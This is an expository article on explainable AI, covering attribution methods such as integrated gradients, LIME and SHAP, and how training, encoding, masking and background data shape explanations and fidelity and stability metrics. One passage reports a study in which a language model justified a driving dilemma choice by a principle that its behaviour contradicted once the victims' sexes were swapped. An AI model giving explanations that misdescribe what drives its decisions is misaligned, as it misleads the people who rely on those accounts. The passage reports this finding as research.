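# How design and deployment decisions shape the explanations of AI models

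## What explanation methods compute and what they need from a model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that studies why models give the outputs they do. A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and a person reading them would learn almost nothing about why a bank's model turned down one applicant. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of what produced that output.

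Several design and deployment choices can each change which explanation methods run on a model and what they return. These choices include the training data, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the architecture, how the model is shrunk before release and what access users get. People usually choose an explanation method once the model is finished and treat that choice as separate from how the model was made. Understanding how the two are connected requires knowing roughly what the methods compute.

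A built-in explanation comes from a part of the model that helps compute the output and that designers included to provide the explanation. The simplest example is a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. The model only adds up its terms, and each term $w_j x_j$ is the contribution of one feature. Some deep networks have a comparable part, such as a layer of named concepts through which the prediction passes. Most of the methods below are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model that was not trained to supply the explanation. Most return an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature, concept or training example contributed to the output.

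### Methods that use gradients and internal layers

The oldest of these methods for deep image networks is also the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and approximated a network by a linear function close to one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient,

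$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0},$$

where $x_0$ is the image and $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the score the network gives the class before it turns scores into probabilities. An image goes in, and a map with one value per pixel comes out. The method needs a differentiable model and access to its gradients. It is cheap: one backward pass, the operation that training itself relies on, yields every derivative at once.

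A gradient describes the slope at a single point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet it has already levelled off by the time $x$ reaches 2, so the gradient there is zero and the only input gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

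$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The baseline $x'$ is an input, such as a black image, whose values replace features to represent their absence. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method needs the same access to the model as the plain gradient, but it takes 20 to 300 gradient calls instead of one.

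Grad-CAM uses the feature maps inside a convolutional network. The network slides small filters over an image, and each feature map is a grid that records where one filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) took the maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, averaged the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is a heatmap of the regions that support the class. The heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network they used, and the method needs a layer whose units still correspond to places in the image.

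Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and hands the score back through the network. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each unit $i$ that feeds it the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

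where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. The method needs the weights and activations of a model that splits into layers. Bach and colleagues were open about a looseness in it: they defined LRP by constraints, and several different rules satisfy them.

Design choices that leave a network's outputs unchanged can still change some explanations of it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that two networks with identical outputs on every input should get identical attributions. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes. LRP fails it because it can produce different heatmaps for two such networks if their internals differ. Grad-CAM may have the same problem, since it also reads an internal layer.

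### Methods that query the model from outside

The crudest way to explain a model without looking inside is to replace one feature at a time with the baseline and record the drop in the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many features at once. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random subset of words deleted or image patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

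SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperated. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $n$ for the number of features. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

which is the average change that feature $i$ makes when features join one by one, taken over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among additive explanations only these scores satisfy three conditions together, one of which is that the scores account exactly for the output. The uniqueness holds only once somebody has decided what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. In practice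 SHAP usually approximates this by drawing values for the absent features from a sample of rows, the background data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) sets out alternatives, among them baseline Shapley, where absent features take fixed baseline values. Twenty features already make more than a million subsets, so software approximates the sum. The Kernel SHAP version needs only outputs and background data; faster versions exploit the structure of particular model types.

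A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, searched for an input $x'$ that minimises $\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures distance from the real input, and $\lambda$ grows until the model's output $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$. The optimiser they used works with gradients, so whoever runs this search needs some access to the model's internals, although the person who receives the explanation needs none.

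The choice of $d$ can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades and asked what changes would bring one strong student down to an average predicted score. With plain squared distance, the answer included an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. When they kept the same model and student but scaled each feature by its typical spread and added up absolute changes, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and only the entrance exam score changed, from 48 to 32.4.

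### Concepts and written explanations

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, a method that explains a network's predictions using concepts such as "striped", which are easier for people to understand than pixels. The user defines a concept by collecting example images; about 30 were enough in some of the paper's experiments. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations on those images from its activations on random ones, which gives a direction in activation space. TCAV then tests whether a small step in that direction raises the logit of a class such as "zebra", and reports the fraction of zebra images for which it does. It needs the network's activations and gradients but no retraining. Because even a meaningless set of images yields a direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times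 with new random images and discarded concepts with inconsistent scores.

Unlike older models, language models can be asked why they gave an answer. Their written account is called a self-explanation, and obtaining one requires only text access to the model. Self-explanations can also take a testable form, such as an edit to the input that is meant to change the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models write such edits and checked whether the predictions changed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that self-explanations involve real introspection, because the model produces them by the same process as any other text, with no separate record of how it reached its answer.

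### One function, several answers

A toy model shows how much the results of correct methods can differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there is a difference of 1 to explain.

The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which equals $(1, 1)$ at this point. Removing one feature at a time also gives $(1, 1)$, since $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$ and likewise for the other feature. Either way, the scores add up to 2, twice the total to be attributed. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) attributes the surplus to double counting, because single-feature removal assigns the whole joint effect to every feature involved.

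The baseline Shapley value averages over two orders. If $x_1$ joins first, it adds $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 0$, and if it joins second, it adds $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$. The average is 0.5, and by symmetry $x_2$ also gets 0.5. Integrated gradients follow the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$, and $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5$. So both methods return $(0.5, 0.5)$.

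Both values are correct, but for different questions. Suppose $x_1$ stands for a steady income and $x_2$ for collateral, and the bank lends only to people with both. An applicant who wants to know how losing her job would affect the loan needs the answer 1. An auditor who is dividing credit for the approval needs 0.5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws a similar distinction between removal, which is better at describing each feature in isolation, and integrated gradients, which is better at capturing features that act together. A counterfactual search would return a changed input rather than a score, and the result would not be unique, because $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are equally close inputs with output 0.

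The agreement between Shapley values and integrated gradients depends partly on the function. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at the same point, integrated gradients give $(2/3, 1/3)$ and Shapley values still give $(1/2, 1/2)$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains that integrated gradients divide a joint term according to the power of each feature in it, while Shapley values divide it equally among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues found a larger disagreement for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, where integrated gradients, their own method, give $x_1$ all the credit and Shapley values split it evenly. They called the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

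### Fidelity, stability and usefulness

People commonly judge explanations by their fidelity, stability and usefulness. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as slight noise or a random seed. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. In the toy model, the scores $(1,1)$ are exact as slopes but wrong as shares, so a claim of fidelity has to state which question the scores are meant to answer.

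An explanation can easily have one desirable property and lack another. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps from networks with random weights resemble those from the trained network. A map that barely changes when the learned weights are replaced with random ones is stable, but it can't reveal much about what the network learned. The gradient of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is accurate but unstable when the two inputs are nearly equal. It is $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1.01, 1)$. Both gradients give the slope exactly, yet changing each input by 0.01 switches which input the explanation identifies as important.

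Usefulness is also distinct from fidelity. The weights of a linear model with thousands of features describe it perfectly, but Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that no reader can be expected to make sense of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Those arguments might improve the decision even if they misdescribe how the model reached its own view. Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue in the same position paper that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These claims are consistent only if the doctor treats the text as argument and not as a report on the model.

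A model's explanation can be fluent and still lead people to mispredict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Anyone who relied on its explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

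### Where design decisions enter

Developers make decisions about a model at five stages. At the data stage, they choose how to encode features and whether the model sees inputs with parts missing. For training, they choose the loss, any penalties added to it, and the random seed. The architecture determines whether the model has the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs, or a part that supplies a built-in explanation. Compression makes the model smaller, for example by storing its weights less precisely. At release, developers decide whether others get access to only the model's text or also to its probabilities, gradients, weights or training data.

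Some design and deployment decisions determine whether an explanation method can be used at all. A service that returns only text rules out integrated gradients, whatever model it runs. Other decisions allow a method to run but change its output, which is harder to notice. For example, LIME and SHAP query the model on inputs with parts removed. If training never included such inputs, it didn't determine how the model should respond to them, and the explanation rests partly on arbitrary responses.

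Papers that introduce post-hoc methods tend to advertise that the methods work on any finished model. Selvaraju and colleagues promised explanations "without architectural changes or re-training", and Kim and colleagues listed "plug-in readiness" among their goals. These claims are fair if they mean only that the code will run on a suitable network. A common further assumption is that the output can be read the same way however the model was trained. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) identified this assumption as the basis of post-hoc attribution and reported evidence against it. With the rest of an image network frozen, the way the final classification layer was trained strongly affected the attributions, although that layer held less than 10% of the parameters.

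Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue more broadly that standard training rewards only prediction. It does not require a model to respond sensibly to missing inputs or to organise its activations in units that people recognise, so post-hoc methods look for structure that the model was never trained to have. They have a stake in this argument because they built a language model with built-in explanations as the alternative. They concede that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but object that ordinary training does not guarantee it.

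## How fidelity and stability are measured

Measuring usefulness takes tests with people, but researchers can compute fidelity and stability directly from a model and its explanations. Fidelity is harder to measure than stability because there is no known correct explanation to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Most researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes as much as it should.

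### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked feature with a baseline, runs the model, records the score of the class being explained, then replaces the next feature and repeats. A good explanation makes the resulting curve fall quickly. Its average height is

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\bigl(x_{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked features and $L$ is the number of steps. Lower is better. Insertion runs the other way: it starts from the baseline alone and restores features from the highest-ranked down, so a good explanation makes the curve rise quickly.

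A model with four features is small enough to do by hand. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, used $f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ with the input $(1,1,1,1)$. Because the model is linear, the correct attribution is simply $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4)$, and the features should go in the order $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$. With zero as the baseline, the curve is:

| Features removed | Output | Drop from 1.0 |
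|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_4, x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $x_4, x_2, x_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The average output is 0.25 and the average drop is 0.75. Many papers report the average drop as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where higher is better. Removing the features in the opposite order gives an average drop of 0.5, the worst possible for this model.

For text, researchers usually report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Both start from a rationale $R$, the set of words that the explanation selects:

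$$\mathrm{Comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(R) = f(x) - f(R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Edin and colleagues average both over every possible number of removed words. By that definition, the correct explanation of $f_1$ has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, as computed above, and a sufficiency of 0.5.

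### Why two models are hard to compare

Edin and colleagues compare the first model, $f_1$, with a second, $f_2(x) = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$, which ignores $x_1$. The correct explanation of $f_2$ produces drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average score of 0.9, while the correct explanation of $f_1$ scores 0.75. Even the wrong ranking $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$ for $f_2$, which puts the unused feature $x_1$ second, scores higher than that, at 0.8.

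The score is higher for $f_2$ because that model relies on fewer features. The usual measure of this concentration, or sparsity, is the Gini index. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest in absolute size,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{|\phi_{(k)}|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}\cdot\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}.$$

$G$ is 0 when all features have equal scores and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has the whole score. For the correct attributions, it is 0.25 for $f_1$ and 0.55 for $f_2$. In any linear model whose contributions are non-negative and add up to 1, the average drop for the correct ranking is $(1 + G + 1/n)/2$, where $n$ is the number of features. So among perfect explanations of such models with the same number of features, the deletion score depends only on sparsity.

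Real models differ just as much. For short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues searched every order of removal and found that the largest average drop possible was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared models using such scores, some to support training strategies meant to make models more interpretable.

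Another problem with deletion tests is that, like LIME and SHAP, they query the model on inputs with parts removed, which it may never have seen in training. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard image network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than from the loss of information.

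This makes comparisons between two models unreliable. Suppose only one of them was trained on masked images. The output of the model trained without masking collapses whichever pixels are removed first, which improves its score on a deletion test. The model trained with masking recognises an object from a few patches, which improves its scores on insertion and sufficiency tests. Neither improvement shows that the explanation is better. A network may also treat a blank region as evidence for some class, an error known as missingness bias. To address these problems, Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness to require that scores predict the effects of valid interventions on the input. For masking, an intervention is valid if the model was trained on masked inputs.

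### Designs that reduce the confound

The easiest control is to run the same deletion test with a random ranking for each model and report how far the explanation beats it. This removes much of the effect of fragility, since a fragile model also collapses under random deletion, but it does not remove the effect of sparsity. In the toy example, a random ranking gives an expected drop of 0.625 for both models, so the perfect explanation beats it by 0.125 for $f_1$ and by 0.275 for $f_2$.

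Edin and colleagues deal with sparsity by rescaling each score so that the worst order of removal for that model and input gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both perfect explanations then score 1, and the wrong ranking of $f_2$ scores 0.82. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is infeasible beyond about a dozen features. An approximate search took about one minute for an input with 100 features and ten minutes for one with 512 tokens, and models trained on one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide as the others did. On that dataset, the rank correlation between the models' order on comprehensiveness before and after rescaling was only 0.25. The order of explanation methods within a model changed little, with a correlation of 0.90. Raw scores therefore seem acceptable for choosing a method for one model but not for deciding which of two models has better explanations.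 Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the limits are computed from the same masked texts.

Retraining addresses that problem. In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", Hooker and colleagues computed an explanation for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network on the result. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new network could not find elsewhere. They tested the method on artificial data in which 4 of 16 features were informative. A deliberately reversed ranking appeared to work until they retrained the model after each removal. Accuracy then held steady until they started removing informative features, which showed that the ranking was bad. On photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

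ROAR requires a great deal of computation. The study needed 540 modified image datasets and trained five networks for each setting. ROAR also tests a retrained network instead of the one the explanation describes. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) left ROAR out of their comparison, *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, for this reason. A retrained network can use other parts of the image, so they argue that the score reflects what is informative in the data rather than what the original model used.

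The retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. If a method always masks the object, the position of the mask reveals where the object was. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for full images. Their alternative, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect.

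The filling greatly affected consistency. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, or almost no agreement. The new filling raised it to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without, so they dropped retraining, which cut the time to test one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this faster test works only for images, because the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are also persistently biased towards blurrier maps.

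*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining for every explanation method by fine-tuning one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs. The test then removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, up to the share that the copy was fine-tuned to handle. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they contain no information about any explanation.

Zheng and colleagues checked the metric by adding increasing amounts of noise to existing explanations, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. They scored each metric on a scale from −1, if it recovered this ranking perfectly, to +1, if it reversed it. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, with the most important pixels removed first, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, while plain deletion scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, which means that the latter two rated noisier maps above cleaner ones. Every metric recovered the correct ranking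 when the least important pixels were removed first. The check assumes that the original maps were good enough for noise to make them worse.

Fine-tuning two models with the same masks before comparing them should make them similarly tolerant of deletion, but it requires one fine-tuning run per model. The result then applies to the fine-tuned copies, which may not behave exactly like the models people use.

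### How often fidelity metrics disagree

Fidelity metrics can contradict each other even when deletion works as intended. Suppose a model gives a review 0.7 points if it contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, and another 0.3 if it contains "cheap", so a review with all three words scores 1. One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "cheap". Keeping only "superb" preserves 0.7 and keeping only "cheap" preserves 0.3, so the first explanation scores higher on sufficiency. But deleting "superb" changes nothing, since "wonderful" is still there, while deleting "cheap" lowers the score by 0.3, so the second explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness.

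Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared gap, over many perturbations of an input, between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement will not remove the disagreement, because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. An explanation that picks out "superb" may mean that the prediction depends on this word or that the word is enough to support it, and each reading needs its own test. Whoever picks a metric should therefore say which claim matters for their use. This seems right, though the proof does not show how common reversals are.

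In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) also report that metrics often conflict, but they prove that one set of scores can be the best on ten metrics at once if the summed scores of the removed features track the output change, whichever features are removed. No set of scores does this for the review model. Deleting "cheap" alone lowers the output more than deleting "wonderful" alone, so "cheap" needs the higher score. But deleting "superb" and "wonderful" together lowers the output by 0.7, while deleting "superb" and "cheap" lowers it by 0.3, so "wonderful" needs the higher score.

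The same metric can also rank attribution methods differently when the baseline, the value that replaces deleted pixels, changes. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested over 15 methods on one ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the baseline. They use a linear model to show why. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best ranking of features uses both. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the best ranking uses the plain gradient. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, $x_2$ is more important when features are set to zero, and $x_1$ is more important when noise is added.

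Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings across 11 baselines. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it.

Gevaert and colleagues compared metrics on eight datasets and found that results on one dataset often did not carry over to another, so a developer cannot rely on which method scored best elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, recommends using several different metrics and publishing any disagreements between them. A claim that one design choice improves fidelity is much stronger if it still holds with a different metric and baseline.

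### Localisation

Localisation tests avoid deletion altogether by asking where an attribution falls. The grid pointing game joins several images of different classes into a grid, usually two by two, and explains the logit of one class at a time. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) describe the score in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*:

$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside cell } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}.$$

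A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over four cells scores 0.25. The energy pointing game applies the same ratio to an ordinary photograph, using a human-drawn box around the object instead of a cell. Its scores depend on the size of the box, so an even map scores 0.6 if the box fills 60% of the picture.

Good localisation does not imply fidelity, and a faithful map can localise badly. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly. The grid reduces this problem, but Rao and colleagues show a case with two breeds of dog in which features of one dog raised the logit of the other, so attribution in the "wrong" cell may have been correct. They built a stricter test, DiFull, in which each image passes through the network separately and has its own classifier at the end. The other images cannot affect that classifier's output,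 so any attribution to them is certainly an error. The drawback is that nobody would deploy a network wired this way.

Rao and colleagues also found that some apparent differences between methods disappear when all the methods explain the same layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. Comparing localisation scores across two architectures requires the same care. A grid of four photographs is also an unusual input for a network trained on single photographs.

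### Stability and the noise floor

The standard stability test adds slight noise to an input, recomputes the explanation and measures how similar the two explanations are. For image maps, *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured similarity in three ways: Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank; the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast; and a correlation between the directions of edges.

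The common measures for tables and text are rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap, the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two explanations share. They can give very different results. If four features keep their ranks except that the top two swap places, Spearman correlation is 0.8, top-2 overlap is 1 and top-1 overlap is 0. Both measures ignore the size of the scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with coarse age bands in an income model. The typical rank correlation stayed above 0.97 and the top three features did not change, but the SHAP score for age moved substantially, with no change in the predicted class, in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the bands.

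An explanation ought to change when the model's output changes. Relative output stability allows for this by dividing one change by the other:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert,\ \varepsilon\bigr)}.$$

Here $x'$ runs over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted class, $f$ gives the logits, and a small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. The scale of the logits also confounds comparisons between models. Doubling every logit doubles the denominator and so halves the score, but leaves the predicted classes and the relative changes in a gradient explanation the same.

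Smoothing can also make explanations more stable but less specific to the model. When Bansal and colleagues averaged gradient maps over a growing number of noisy copies of an image, the maps of an ordinary ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to those of a ResNet trained differently.

An explanation can change even when the input and model stay the same. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, and Bansal and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could produce a visibly different LIME map. An explanation's noise floor is how much it changes when only the method's seed changes. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a reported shift comes from a design decision or from random variation between runs.

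Patel's experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on the noise floor, which is how far scores shift between runs that differ only in their random seed. Without retraining the model, he explained its predictions for the same 120 people from a census dataset several times with different seeds, first with exact ages and then under six age-band schemes. The shift in Kernel SHAP's score for age exceeded its noise floor under all six schemes, and was typically 2.4 to 59 times as large. On the raw scale, the shift in LIME's score exceeded its floor under only two. Patel used the same random draws before and after each change, while the floor compares different draws, so a shift below the floor could still be real.

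Some methods give almost the same explanation every time they are run on the same input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, ten times on the same input and found zero variance. Kernel SHAP's variance was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between different models. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP nearly deterministic on two of its datasets. When repeated runs don't vary at all, even a trivial difference exceeds the variation between runs, so a study also has to show that the difference is large enough to matter.

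A baseline level of instability is hard to interpret unless the study states what stayed fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) retrained models with new seeds and counted the pairs of features whose order was unstable. It found that 37% of pairs were unstable when the test data also varied between runs and 23% when the test data stayed the same. The change in test data therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent instability.

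Comparing stability between architectures also requires the same explanation method for every model, because otherwise differences between methods would be mixed with differences between models. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) therefore used one method that needs only the model's outputs for every language model it tested, which ruled out gradient methods. Even the same sampling method can be noisier on one model than on another, so each model needs its own noise floor.

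### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues used a test called the parameter-randomisation check to find that some saliency maps barely depend on the learned weights. The tester computes a map for the trained network, replaces the weights with random numbers layer by layer, and recomputes the map each time. If the map still looks much the same at the end, the saliency method fails the check.

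Gevaert and colleagues found that even the results of this check vary considerably between datasets, so passing on one benchmark does not show that a method is reliable for every later model. A pass is also weak evidence in itself. A method that returned new random noise on every run would pass easily, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did.

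## Feature encoding, correlated features and background data

Before training a model on tabular data, developers decide which columns to keep and how to encode them. These decisions can change explanations even when they don't change predictions. The simplest case is a pair of columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal. Suppose both are 0 for half of a lender's applicants and 1 for the other half. The models $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ then agree on every applicant, so the lender can't distinguish them by testing their predictions on its data.

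SHAP scores do differ between the three models if the software draws absent features from the background data without regard to the known ones, as it usually does. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$, the score is then

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$ in the background data. For an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the scores are $(0.5, 0)$ for the first model, $(0, 0.5)$ for the second and $(0.25, 0.25)$ for the third. All of these are correct, because the models are different functions. At $(1, 0)$ their outputs are 1, 0 and 0.5. No applicant has those values, but independent draws produce them.

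The training procedure therefore determines which of the correlated features gets the credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two common penalties for linear models. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights and tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Elastic Net also penalises the squared weights and spreads the weight across the group.

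Encoding can turn one feature into several correlated columns. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so a smoking feature becomes "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no", each of which determines the other. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, point out that an explanation may credit both columns, or only the less natural one. They add up the scores of all the columns that encode race to get one score for it. In the age-band study described earlier, Patel kept each category as one column for the explanation methods and dropped a column that repeated education level as a number. Removing duplicate columns before training takes little effort and avoids the ambiguity.

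### Background data

A SHAP score compares a person with the background data, so a different background can change what the score means. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a credit score for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £40,000. If the background is all applicants, with an average income of £30,000, her income gets a score of +0.1. If the background is approved applicants, with an average of £50,000, it gets −0.1. Both scores are exact, so drawing more background rows would not remove the difference. The first helps explain why she scored above the typical applicant, and the second why she scored below the typical approved applicant.

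Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, apply this reasoning to the common shortcut of replacing the training rows with a few cluster centres found by the k-means algorithm. They argue that SHAP then estimates a different quantity from the one defined by the full training data. In their experiments, the shortcut reduced variation between reruns, but its explanations could differ greatly from those computed with the full data. A cluster centre can also be meaningless. Patel, for example, stored occupations as whole-number codes, and the model would have treated a centre with a fractional code as a person with no occupation.

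In the SHAP software for tree models, leaving out the optional background data also changes how the scores are defined. The documentation suggests supplying 100 to 1,000 random background rows. If the user does, the software by default draws absent values independently of the known ones. Otherwise, it uses the number of training examples that went down each branch of the trees.

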